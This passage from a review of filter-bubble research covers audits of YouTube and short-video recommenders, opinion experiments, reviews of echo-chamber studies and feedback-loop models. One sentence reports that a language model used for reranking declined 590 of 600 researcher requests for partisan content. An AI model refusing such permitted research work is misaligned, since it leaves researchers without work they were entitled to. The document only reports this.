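Another harm is boredom. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, treat the filter bubble as overexposure to similar items. They used a week of records from 7,176 Kuaishou users and 31 broad tags. The more videos with the same tag people had watched in the past hour, the less of the next one they watched and the less time they spent in its comments. Some of this is unavoidable, because watching fifty videos on one subject in an hour requires swiping through them quickly. The pattern is still what one would expect if repetition tires people, even with broad tags.

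Suppose the cooking videos in a man's feed narrow over a year from twenty cuisines to bread, while the rest of the feed stays the same. Under the definition Michiels and colleagues proposed, he is in a filter bubble if the people who run the app caused the change. But he is hardly worse off. He may have taken up baking, and he can still find a curry recipe in seconds.

His narrow taste would become a problem if bread crowded out subjects he would miss, or if the app kept offering bread videos after he lost interest. Li and colleagues give some reason to think that apps overlook part of what people want. The range of creators people followed through searches or friends did not correlate with the range of videos they watched in the recommended feed. To check for either problem, a researcher would have to look at all the subjects in the man's feed and at what the app shows him once he starts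 skipping bread videos.

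## YouTube: the slant of recommendations and their effect on opinions

Most of the worry about YouTube is political, so researchers who study it have scored videos by political slant. The categories that short-video apps use cannot show whether twelve political videos all come from the same side. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She said it kept offering people more extreme versions of whatever they had watched, so that videos of Donald Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

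Her claim combines several that researchers have since tested separately: that recommendations match a viewer's politics, that they grow more extreme from one video to the next, that they are more partisan than what the viewer would have watched anyway, and that they change what the viewer believes. Studies have used each of these as the test of a filter bubble on YouTube, and the results differ from one test to another.

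### Accounts that watched only one side

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated test accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The team then recorded the account's homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 videos, as YouTube does for a viewer who leaves autoplay on.

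To score a video, the team counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures followed by people who had shared it on Twitter. The slant is (R − L) ÷ (R + L). A video whose sharers follow 17 right-wing figures and 3 left-wing ones scores 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. Scores of 0.6 or more count as very right. Like Facebook's scores for news stories, these scores reflect a video's audience, not its content.

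The homepages leaned heavily towards each account's own side:

| Training | First recommendation from own side | First eight from own side | First eight from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 77% | 57% | 23% |
| Very right | 82% | 69% | 14% |

One in seven of the very-right accounts' recommendations came from the left, so this is not a literal bubble, but it is clearly focused exposure. The accounts trained on centrist videos are the nearest thing to a baseline, and 44 per cent of their first recommendations leaned right. The very-right accounts therefore got a little under twice as much right-leaning material in the top position as the centrist accounts.

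Haroon and colleagues read the centrist accounts' results as a sign that YouTube favours the right. But *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), which used 360 accounts in six political groups, reached the opposite conclusion. The direction of the overall skew is still disputed.

The evidence that recommendations intensify as an account watches more videos is much weaker. For the very-right accounts, the proportion of very-right suggestions was 37 per cent higher after 20 videos than at the start, but for the very-left accounts the proportion of very-left suggestions hardly changed. Over those 20 videos, the average slant of the suggestions that matched the account's own category moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. These shifts are tiny, but the measure could not have moved far. For the very-right accounts, it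 covers only very-right videos, which by definition score between 0.6 and 1.

The team also checked the suggestions against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2 per cent of suggestions at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, after which their share declined. Yet 36 per cent of accounts came across at least one, which is consistent with these low shares because a 2 per cent chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance overall. The lists include QAnon and white-identity channels but also categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so how worrying the results are depends partly on which channels were suggested.

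### A bot that copies a person and then stops

An account that ends up with partisan videos does not by itself show that the recommender is responsible, because the same viewer might have watched equally or more partisan videos without it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to compare viewing with and without the recommender. They started from the real browsing records of a panel of Americans, collected by the media measurement company Nielsen between October 2021 and December 2022.

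For each person in the study, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then kept copying the person for another 60 videos. Of the other three, one instead always clicked the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the top 30 sidebar suggestions, and the last picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

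The experiment covered 125 viewing histories, 93 of which showed heavy viewing of far-right channels. Such histories made up only 1.12 per cent of the panel, so a proportional sample would have contained almost none.

The researchers subtracted the partisanship of the videos a rule-following bot watched from that of the videos the copying bot watched. They call the difference the user's preference. A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied, while a negative one means the recommender was pushing the person toward more partisan videos.

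The difference was positive for all three rules. The scale has a standard deviation of 0.08, and a channel counts as far-right above 0.16. In a regression that controls for what the person had watched in the first 60 videos, the baseline difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion, 0.016 for a random sidebar suggestion and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among those 60 widened the difference by another 0.002 to 0.003. The bots differed little for centrist viewers, but for the heaviest far-right viewers the recommender offered much milder videos than they had chosen. The difference did not change as the bots watched more videos, which also counts against the idea that recommendations grow steadily more extreme.

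This need not contradict the audit by Haroon and colleagues, because the two teams used different baselines. For example, if half the videos a man watches are far-right, a bot that copies his viewing and then follows the recommendations might get 30 per cent far-right videos, and a fresh account with no history 2 per cent. The bot's share is fifteen times the fresh account's but lower than the man's own. He is in a filter bubble if the term means a feed that matches a person's politics, but not if it means a feed more partisan than the person would have chosen.

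It is hard to call the gap a preference, because the man picked his real videos with YouTube's suggestions on the screen. The copying bot therefore does not reproduce what he would have watched if the recommender had never existed. If years of suggestions had given him a taste for far-right videos, the experiment would count that taste as his own. The design is well suited to the narrower question of whether someone with a given history gets more or less partisan videos by following the recommender passively from now on.

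Hosseinmardi and colleagues also studied people who had just watched a burst of far-right videos. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, possibly because the recommender responds too strongly to them. In the experiment, the gap between person and bot widened after a burst of three or four videos. So people's later viewing reflected a change in what they wanted to watch more than a change in what YouTube recommended.

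In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right user's viewing history and then switched to a centrist user's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. This is a better test of whether a viewer can leave a bubble than the escape scores from the short-video studies, because it includes a baseline bot that kept watching far-right videos and kept being recommended them.

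All of this applies to YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content and harmful misinformation. Tufekci was writing about the earlier version, which nobody can now recreate. The Nielsen records also leave out phones. The scores apply to whole channels, so a moderate video on a partisan channel counts as partisan.

### How test accounts overstate, and how they understate

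Automated accounts work as well for isolating causes on YouTube as they do in the search audits. Researchers can also run thousands at once and imitate people too rare to appear in a survey. However, the accounts behave in ways that few people do.

A test account that has watched only political videos has no other interests to fill its homepage. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, recorded an ordinary week on the platform for 1,188 frequent users. News channels supplied about 8 per cent of their recommendations, and political videos from other channels made up about 10 or 11 per cent. Together that is one or two videos on a homepage of eight. Even if all of them had matched the viewer's politics, that would be far fewer than the five or six right-leaning videos in eight that the very-right test accounts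 got.

The accounts in the 2023 audit also always followed the suggestions. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their results describe what would happen if people did the same. Real viewers search, open their subscriptions and arrive from other websites. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe research in which people often reached political videos through links outside YouTube, and in which viewers of extremist channels tended to be subscribers already. (This team is separate from the Liu and colleagues who gave news readers sliders.)

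Watch time also matters because YouTube uses it to learn what people like, and a bot that watches thirty seconds of every video gives an odd signal. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had their bots watch each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes.

Studies can also make the opposite error and miss the effects of personalisation. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that most studies had not considered personalisation. They often started from a chosen video and followed the links from it without a viewing history. This method cannot detect how YouTube responds to a particular viewer. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) points out that researchers' models may therefore miss paths to harmful videos.

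Bots that click by rule also miss the effect of a viewer's own choices. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that clicks at random will open one of them a tenth of the time. A person looking for such videos may open one every time, and each click leads YouTube to recommend more. Recommendations can be milder than the viewer's own preferences at every step and still be how the viewer finds the material. Nothing Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured rules this out, because their bots' rules entirely replaced the person's choices.

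One remedy is to record what real people see through a browser extension, as Yu and colleagues did. Another is to compare the bot accounts' feeds with a better baseline. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) compared the political balance of its bots' feeds with the balance expected if TikTok recommended videos only on measures such as views, likes and follower counts. This comparison is useful because a skew that popularity can explain calls for a different response from one it can't.

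### Four experiments on opinions

To test whether a one-sided feed changes viewers' opinions, Liu and colleagues built a website that looks and works much like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and the recommendations that YouTube attached to them. They ran four experiments with 8,883 American participants in all. The first was about gun control, on which the parties are sharply divided, and the others were about the minimum wage, on which they are less divided.

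In the first three experiments, people answered questions about their opinions and came back about a week later to watch videos. Those whose answers placed them in the most liberal or most conservative third were assigned a first video from their own side, while the middle third were assigned a liberal or conservative one at random. After each video, they chose the next from four suggestions. Half the participants got two suggestions from each side, and the other half got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not. They could watch up to five videos, and on average spent 23 minutes on the site. Then they answered the opinion questions again.

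The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who saw balanced suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Participants also favoured their own side by themselves. Across all these groups, they chose videos that matched their views 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random.

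The slanted suggestions hardly changed opinions. The researchers averaged the policy answers into a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. In the experiment on gun control and the first one on the minimum wage, they found no effect on anyone's policy views. In the third experiment, conservatives who got slanted suggestions ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones, and the difference was 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Trust in the media and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

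Liu and colleagues describe the two exceptions as small. By their conversion, a shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16 per cent of people moving one step along a five-point scale on every question, so 0.05 corresponds to 20 per cent. That is not negligible for 23 minutes of viewing. But the second experiment, on the same issue, found neither effect, although it analysed only 1,679 people, compared with 2,715 in the third, and so was less likely to detect either.

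The slanted and balanced conditions were also more alike than their names suggest. The slant followed the last video, so anyone who picked the one dissenting suggestion got a set that leaned the other way next time. If a viewer clicks at random, the chance of landing on the same side as the opening video is 75 per cent for the first choice, 62.5 for the second, 56 for the third and 53 for the fourth. The average is about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under balanced suggestions, a difference of about half a video over four choices. The experiments therefore show that a modest tilt in the suggestions has little immediate effect, but they do not show that one-sided viewing has none.

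The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. It gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, without any choice, like YouTube's autoplay. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout and others became more extreme, but both kinds had the same effect on opinions. Among moderates, whether the videos were liberal or conservative did have a modest effect. The team had built the escalating sequences by hand because, in the real recommendations it had collected, extreme videos led on average to slightly milder ones.

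Liu and colleagues checked that the design could detect persuasion. In the earlier experiments, moderates who got slanted recommendations and whose first video was conservative ended up slightly more conservative than those whose first video was liberal. This difference disappeared when the recommendations were balanced.

### Is 23 minutes long enough?

One objection is that radicalisation, if it happens, takes months or years, so an afternoon's viewing would not produce it. Liu and colleagues reply that most evidence about persuasion comes from much shorter exposures than theirs. They reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal *PNAS* in which people read or watched something and then gave opinions or made decisions. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and their own participants watched for nearly fourteen times as long. One of the reviewed experiments, by Tappin and colleagues, shifted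 views on immigration and welfare policy with videos averaging 52 seconds.

The reply is convincing against the idea that nothing could have happened in 23 minutes. But many short experiments compare people who got a persuasive message with people who got none, whereas here both groups watched political videos and only the mixture differed. The reply also doesn't address effects that accumulate. An effect of 0.002 per session would be far too small for these experiments to detect, but over a hundred sessions it would add up to 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, if none of it faded in between. It is unknown whether opinions behave like that, and they may just as well drift back by the next morning.

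The researchers accept most of this. They cannot rule out effects of long exposure, effects on a small and susceptible group, or effects of YouTube as it was before they collected their recommendations. Those recommendations followed from the last video watched but were not otherwise personalised to anyone's viewing history. The researchers doubt that a bigger experiment is feasible, because they had trouble finding enough people willing to take part in this one. The evidence supports their claim that polarisation from recommendations "is not everywhere".

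### Playing news in the background

In the winter of 2022–23, Yu and colleagues ran a four-week field experiment on the real accounts of frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension. After a week of recording, the extension began to play a news video in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open for one group. These participants did not watch the videos, but YouTube counted them in their viewing history. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from the centre and one from the right, and experts had rated all the outlets as reliable. A second group got a banner on YouTube about the benefits of following the news, and a control group got nothing.

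Over the two weeks of treatment, news rose from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent of the videos that the background-news group watched, and from 7.9 to 16.4 per cent of what YouTube recommended to them. The control group watched slightly less news than before. The banner had no detectable effect. A week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19 per cent of recommendations, but only 8.7 per cent of viewing. The team had first tried the idea on 8,600 test accounts that replayed real people's histories, where the number of news recommendations also rose with the number of videos played.

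This is direct evidence of the feedback that Pariser called the you-loop, although here it ran toward more news, which he would have liked. Yu and colleagues estimated both directions of this loop from day to day. One percentage point more news in someone's recommendations led to 0.16 points more news in what they watched. One point more news in what they watched led to only 0.02 points more in the next day's recommendations.

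Yu and colleagues also scored political slant, in much the same way as the 2023 audit. Before the treatment, the news and political videos that YouTube recommended to very conservative participants had an average score of 0.35, while the ones they watched averaged 0.59. For very liberal participants, the recommendations averaged only −0.13. Everybody got recommendations on their own side, and almost every group then chose the more partisan videos from those recommended, which agrees with both earlier findings.

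The balanced background videos moved recommendations towards the centre, from 0.35 to 0.24 for the very conservative and from −0.13 to −0.02 for the very liberal. People's viewing also became less one-sided. The figures for the last week are less reliable because fewer people were still active and because, for most of them, the week fell over Christmas or New Year.

Yu and colleagues detected no effect on participants' political attitudes. They asked about political participation, belief in true and false claims, hostility between the parties and support for democratic norms, and related the answers to how much news people had watched. This is a weaker method than comparing the randomly assigned groups directly. The researchers also say that two weeks may be too short. In a three-month Facebook experiment in 2020, researchers pushed down posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect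 on attitudes.

These results offer little support for a filter bubble in people's opinions. The low level of news viewing before the treatment might be more concerning for anyone worried that subjects disappear from what people watch. Fewer than one in twenty videos watched by frequent YouTube users were news, and a change to their viewing history that they hardly noticed quadrupled that share.

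### Letting a language model order the sidebar

Most of these studies describe recommenders that predict engagement. Platforms can now also use a language model to order suggestions based on what the videos are about. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests how that would affect political exposure. The researchers reused the sidebars that bots had recorded for the 2024 experiment and cut the viewing histories of 97 people into 9,848 overlapping sessions. Each session held ten watched videos and the 30 suggestions that followed. Three models reordered those suggestions: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8.

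The main measure is the chance that a video from the viewer's political side ranks above one that is not. A score of 0.5 means the order favors neither. The researchers concentrated on right-leaning viewers because there were too few left-leaning sessions for stable results. YouTube's order scored 0.50. When the instructions asked the three models only for a good match with the person's recent viewing, and did not tell them to consider politics, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and the political variety of the top ten fell.

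The study measures how YouTube ordered a list of suggestions it had already chosen, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that the sidebar was balanced. If 24 of the 30 suggestions lean right, an order that ignores politics will put four right-leaning videos in the top five on average. The matching that Haroon and colleagues observed could come entirely from YouTube's earlier choice of which videos to list.

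The researchers made the same calculation for videos that a classifier had labelled conspiratorial or extreme. They also tried a second set of instructions, which asked the models to keep the list relevant but to broaden its topics and viewpoints and move such videos down. The figures give the chance that a problematic video ranks above another one:

| Ordering | Match the viewer's history | Match, broaden and demote |
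|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

YouTube's order scored 0.48, so plain matching moved problematic videos up the list with two of the models and made no clear difference with Sol. The longer instructions moved them down with all three. They also removed most of the models' gain in relevance, though the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. The political variety of the top ten returned to about YouTube's level but did not exceed it.

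The absolute numbers are uncertain because human raters judged about four in ten of the videos the classifier flagged to be unproblematic, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately. The comparison between the columns is more reliable, since the same labels apply to both. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study covers exposure but not clicks or opinions.

In a separate test, Ghasemian and colleagues used constructed watch histories to see whether the models gave priority to a viewer's topic or politics. Each history contained only strongly partisan videos on one subject, and the models had to choose between videos on that subject from the opposing side and videos on other subjects from the viewer's side. On abortion and immigration, they favored the same subject, so the viewer would have seen opposing arguments. On elections, a less distinct subject that overlaps with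 the others, they tended to favor the viewer's side. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan content, Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, and the other two models complied.

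## What the cases share and where they differ

Twelve of the main studies of search, social media, films, news and video differ in almost every choice that goes into an operational definition. The table compares these choices. Its last column names the one most likely to have changed each study's finding if the researchers had chosen differently. That column is a judgement, because researchers have seldom repeated these studies with a different choice.

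| Study | Observed in | Content | Measure | Baseline | Time span | Verdict | Choice most likely to change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafft and colleagues, Google | Exposure | Parties and politicians | Links two people share | Other people's results at the same moment | Single searches over five weeks | No isolated bubbles | Counting local results and familiar websites as personalisation |
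| Bakshy and colleagues, Facebook | Exposure and clicks | Hard news | Share from the other side | Friends' posts | Six months, pooled | Slight effect of ranking | Using random sharing as the baseline |
| González-Bailón and colleagues, Facebook | Exposure and engagement | Political news | Segregation of audiences | Everything a user could have seen | 2020 election | Ranking increases segregation | Counting links instead of websites |
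| Flaxman and colleagues, web browsing | Consumption | News and opinion | Distance between readers, and contact with the other side | Direct visits to news sites | Three months | More distance but more contact | Using only one of the two measures |
| Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, MovieLens | Exposure and consumption | Films | Distance between films' tags | Users who ignored recommendations | From three months after sign-up | Followers narrow less | Comparing followers only with their own past |
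| Michiels and colleagues, two news sites | Exposure | News articles | Variety of topics and of politics | Readers at other stages after sign-up | From sign-up | Small early fall in topics, none detected in politics | Which kind of variety to test |
| Anwar and colleagues, simulation | Consumption | Items on a line of genres | Between-person ÷ within-person diversity | No recommendations | 100 rounds | Methods that use past behaviour weaken the effect | Measuring only each person's range |
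| Lee and colleagues, Washington Post | Exposure and consumption | News topics | Topics per reader, similarity of readers | Search page without AI answers | Five weeks | Wider reading, more overlap | Not counting a displayed answer as reading |
| Sukiennik and colleagues, short video | Consumption | Video categories | Share of categories seen | Earlier weeks and the median user | One year | Narrowing mainly at the broadest level | The level of category |
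| Haroon and colleagues, YouTube | Exposure | Political videos | Share from the account's own side | Centrist accounts | 100 videos, then 20 more | Recommendations match the account's politics | Comparing with what a viewer would have chosen |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | What bots watch | Partisan channels | Partisanship of the videos | The real viewer's choices | 60 videos | Recommendations milder than partisan viewers' choices | Comparing with an account that has no history |
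| Liu, Hu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | Choices and opinions | Videos on two policy issues | Opinion scale | Balanced suggestions | 23 minutes on average | Hardly any effect on opinions | Following viewers for months |

The choice of baseline decides the finding in four of the twelve rows, more often than any other choice. Researchers who compare people with their own past usually find narrowing, as they did for film raters, new readers of two news sites, users of Chinese short-video apps and Americans who voted on thirty political articles. Researchers who compare users of a recommender with non-users more often find that it slowed the narrowing or changed little. One exception is a field experiment on Spotify, in which personalised podcast recommendations narrowed people's listening.

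Studies using several definitions found that the political material people chose on Google, Facebook and YouTube was more one-sided than what the software showed them. Choosing only a few items would not produce this gap by itself. If 40 of the 100 stories in a feed oppose a reader's views and the reader opens ten at random, four of the ten will be opposing stories on average. On Kuaishou, people also watched a narrower range of categories than the app showed them, partly because they watched fewer videos, and fewer videos cover fewer categories. The finding does not rule out an effect of the software, because people's choices affect what it shows them later.

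### What the reviews found

Methods and definitions matter in these twelve studies, and they should matter in a larger sample too. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Terren and Borge-Bravo, 2021) reviewed 55 studies of whether echo chambers exist on social media. All the studies that found clear evidence of them used digital trace data, the records people leave when they follow, share or like something. All the studies that found no evidence used self-reported data, such as survey answers.

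Each kind of data can mislead. Traces from one platform miss everything a person reads elsewhere, and someone who shares only allies' articles may read many others. Survey answers depend on memory, and people may like to think of themselves as open-minded. A man who retweets only Labour politicians but watches the BBC news every evening would look isolated in his traces and well informed in a survey, and both descriptions would be accurate. Terren and Borge-Bravo recommend combining traces and surveys. They found that no study without trace data had clear evidence of an echo chamber, but this doesn't mean that every study of traces finds one.

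This split cannot explain the disagreements about filter bubbles in the table, because none of the twelve teams relied on people's memories of what had reached them.

Hartmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies. Studies of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, and studies that used computational methods often supported the idea of echo chambers. Studies of the content people were exposed to and of their wider media use, including surveys, tended to challenge it.

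The two groups could reach opposite conclusions about the same people, even if they agreed on every connection and post. Suppose half the accounts on a network are left-wing and half right-wing, and everybody follows 70 accounts from their own side and 30 from the other. A researcher who maps the connections will find two distinct clusters, because people follow their own side far more than chance would predict. A researcher who reads the feeds will find that about 30 per cent of the posts come from the other side, and could conclude that people are not isolated.

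Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research on echo chambers and filter bubbles together. According to Albert and colleagues, reviewers often do this because researchers use the two terms interchangeably, although the same reviewers stress that the terms differ. Merging them keeps a review from missing relevant studies that use the other term, but the combined tally can't be used to answer a question about software. A map of who follows whom can be counted as evidence for the merged idea, and an audit of Google News as evidence against it, even though the first examined no algorithm and the second no group.

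*Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 Reuters Institute review by Arguedas and colleagues, defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can amplify messages and shield them from rebuttal. It defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce without any active choice by the user. Data from a single platform cannot establish either, because someone who sees one side on Twitter may see the other on television. By that rule, eleven of the twelve studies in the table could not have confirmed a filter bubble. The exception is the study by Flaxman and colleagues, who recorded reading across many websites, though they had no record of what people watched on television.

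Few people meet such a strict standard. The Reuters Institute review cites a 2020 survey in which about 2 per cent of people in the UK used only news sources with left-leaning audiences and about 5 per cent used only sources with right-leaning ones. Of the seven countries in that study, only in the United States did more than 10 per cent of people rely on partisan sources alone. In browsing records from Britain's 2019 election, the proportion was 2 per cent among Labour voters and 4 per cent among Conservative voters.

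In all seven countries, many more people regularly read no online news than are in partisan echo chambers. This definition doesn't count them as being in an echo chamber, because they have no partisan sources. Someone who worries about people missing important subjects might still be more concerned about those who read no online news than about the partisans.

Arguedas and colleagues conclude that algorithms generally make people's news use slightly more diverse, and they find no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025), a computer-science paper, states nearly the opposite, that earlier studies "collectively affirm" a filter bubble effect in recommender systems. But it describes the effect as declining content diversity, which can occur even when a person gets news from both political sides. The studies it cites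 include a simulation and a mathematical model, which can show how a bubble might form but not that one has formed. The first study it lists, by Nguyen and colleagues, found less narrowing among MovieLens users who followed the recommendations than among those who did not.

### Three kinds of bubble

Albert and colleagues searched only for the term "filter bubble", to see what researchers meant by it. In four databases they found 626 different papers from 2011 to the end of 2024. They kept 116 after removing, among others, papers without empirical work and papers that mainly examined the consequences of an assumed bubble. They analysed these in batches of ten and stopped after 40, when new papers no longer added anything to their scheme. Another team member tried the finished scheme on seven newer papers and found nothing to change. Because the team picked most of the 40 for what they might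 add to the scheme, the sample does not show how common each kind of bubble is in the literature.

The scheme distinguishes three kinds of bubble by where researchers look for them. They look for an algorithmic exposure bubble in what the system shows, a user-behaviour-narrowing bubble in what people do with it, and a preference-reinforcement bubble in what people want or believe. One study can look for several kinds.

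| Kind of bubble | Studies that Albert and colleagues place there | Other cases, by where the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic exposure | Haim and colleagues (Google News); Michiels and colleagues; MovieLens | Krafft and colleagues; Haroon and colleagues; Bakshy and colleagues and González-Bailón and colleagues (feeds); Lee and colleagues (displayed answers) |
| User-behaviour narrowing | Anwar and colleagues; MovieLens | Flaxman and colleagues; Sukiennik and colleagues; Bakshy and colleagues and González-Bailón and colleagues (clicks and other engagement); Lee and colleagues (opened articles) |
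| Preference reinforcement | Gausen and colleagues (simulated social media) | Liu, Hu and colleagues; Nyhan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues (attitudes) |

The experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues does not fit any single row, because it treats the gap between people's choices and the software's recommendations as a preference. Stray and colleagues list inferring preferences from behaviour among the common weaknesses of the literature. The opinion experiments by Liu, Hu and colleagues fit the last row because of what they measured, but Albert and colleagues might have excluded them as research on consequences.

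Evidence is thinnest for preference reinforcement. Several of the studies that Albert and colleagues place in this category are models in which the researchers set the rule for how people change their minds. Gausen and colleagues, for instance, simulated users under four algorithms with different objectives. The experiments with real people lasted from 23 minutes to three months and detected little or no change in opinions.

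Across all three kinds, Albert and colleagues found that researchers mostly varied the algorithm and seldom the interface, the stock of items or the decisions of editors and managers. One exception is an experiment by Bharadhwaj and Srivastava, who compared people's browsing when new browser tabs showed recommendations and when they were blank. According to their title, the recommendations "strongly concentrate web browsing to familiar sources". Researchers also paid less attention to the social setting than to the algorithm, and only about half of the 40 studies included it. Yet in Bechmann and Nielbo's study of Facebook feeds, the number of friends and liked pages predicted who was in a filter bubble better than demographics did.

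The type of study does not predict its conclusion. Krafft and colleagues and Haroon and colleagues both studied exposure but reached opposite conclusions because they compared different things.

### Real and apparent disagreement

Two studies really disagree if they apply the same definition and get different findings. If their definitions differ, the disagreement may be only apparent, and one way to check is to recalculate one study's result using the other's definition. This check showed that definitions largely accounted for the different findings in the German and American search audits, in work on Facebook's ranking once researchers counted links instead of websites, and in two simulations of homogenisation that paired users differently.

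Researchers can't always recalculate results with a common measure. The short-video studies by Li and colleagues and by Sukiennik and colleagues found narrowing at different category levels, but they used different measures. Until somebody applies one measure to both sets of records, nobody can tell whether the difference in findings comes from the apps or from the measures.

Some disagreements look real. Two audits of YouTube with automated accounts reached different conclusions about whether its recommendations favour the left or the right. A more important dispute is whether using a recommender narrows the range of things a person chooses. The MovieLens study and the simulation by Aridor and colleagues suggest that it doesn't, while the Spotify experiment and the study of music streaming suggest that it does. The four studies measured variety in different ways, but all looked at individual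 range and compared what a recommender leads people to with what they choose without it.

The time lost to a bad choice might explain some of this. Nguyen's explanation of the MovieLens result depends on the hours it takes to watch a film. A song takes three minutes, so listeners may explore without encouragement, in which case a system that plays them more of what they like can only reduce their exploration. This does not explain the podcast result, since an episode can last as long as a film. An experiment that randomly gave or withheld recommendations in several of these settings, using the same measure of range in each, could settle the question.

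### One definition, or a label for each study

Real disagreements would be easy to recognise if everyone used the same definition. The best candidate is from Michiels and colleagues, who require that a person's recommendations become less diverse and that the people behind the system caused the change. So far, only some researchers have adopted it. Liu and colleagues, who gave news readers sliders, describe filter bubbles in terms of content that reinforces existing beliefs. Albert and colleagues note that many researchers measure filter bubbles without defining them.

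Even if everyone adopted the definition, two teams could still pick different dimensions of diversity and report opposite results about the same website. The definition would also exclude the BP searches, the anecdote that made the term famous, because nothing in them narrowed over time. That will make it hard to get journalists and politicians to use it.

Michiels and Leysen, who helped write that definition and also worked with Albert, have since proposed a less demanding approach. Researchers would keep their own definitions, and reviewers would sort studies by kind before comparing them. This works on existing studies and requires no agreement about what a filter bubble is. It would have prevented the clash between the Reuters Institute review and the computer-science paper, because readers would have known that the review was about enclosure and the paper was about declining variety.

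But labels for the three kinds would not be enough. The verdict depends mainly on whether researchers look at exposure or consumption in only one row of the table, the Washington Post's. The baseline matters more often, and the labels don't include it. The full scheme comes closer, because it also records which part of the system a study varied and whether the study followed repeated exchanges, but it doesn't set a threshold. A more useful label would include where the researchers looked, what baseline they used, how long a period they covered, and how large a difference they would have accepted as a bubble.

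### Feedback loops

Stray and colleagues would rather study a feedback loop than ask whether filter bubbles exist. In this loop, what people engage with affects what the system shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. This adds opinions to Pariser's you-loop. Evidence of the loop has to cover all three effects and measure the same things in the same way throughout. Existing studies rarely do this, so researchers can't simply combine their results.

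Stray and colleagues describe how researchers might test a video platform they suspect of pushing people towards violent extremism. The researchers would first build software that rates how extreme a video is. They could measure engagement as the chance that a user watches at least two minutes of a video, given its extremity and position in the feed. They would measure what the platform shows by the average extremity of its recommendations, and what people think by a questionnaire on sympathy for violent radicalisation.

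Three experiments would follow. A browser extension could engage with extreme videos in the background to see whether the recommendations change. The researchers could alter the mix of videos in people's feeds and survey their sympathies before and after. For ethical reasons, they might only make the feeds milder. Finally, they would check whether people whose sympathies had weakened also chose milder videos. Stray and colleagues suggest running all this for perhaps six months, with enough people to detect large effects in small groups.

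The YouTube experiment by Yu and colleagues covers part of such a loop, for news instead of extremism, and its figures allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Playing news in the background raised the share of news in what people watched by 14.2 points and in what YouTube recommended by 8.5 points, so each extra point of viewing raised recommendations by about 0.6 points. In the other direction, each extra point of recommendations raised viewing by 0.16 points. If a woman starts watching one point more news, YouTube recommends 0.6 points more, which leads her to watch another 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 points, then another 0.009, and so on. In total, her viewing rises by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.096), or about 1.11 points.

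By this estimate, the loop adds about a tenth to the original change and then fades. It would grow without limit only if the product of the two effects were 1 or more. Stray and colleagues also expect any real loop to level off, because platforms add variety and people have other sources and limited time. The estimate is crude because it combines a two-week average with a day-to-day effect. It also leaves out changes in opinion, so a loop that works by changing people's minds could be stronger.

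The proposal usefully separates responsibilities. Of the three effects, only the one from engagement to recommendations belongs to the algorithm, and a platform can change it fairly easily. The other two depend on psychology and society. Users and video makers also adapt whenever a platform changes its recommender, and none of the experiments in the table could capture that adaptation.

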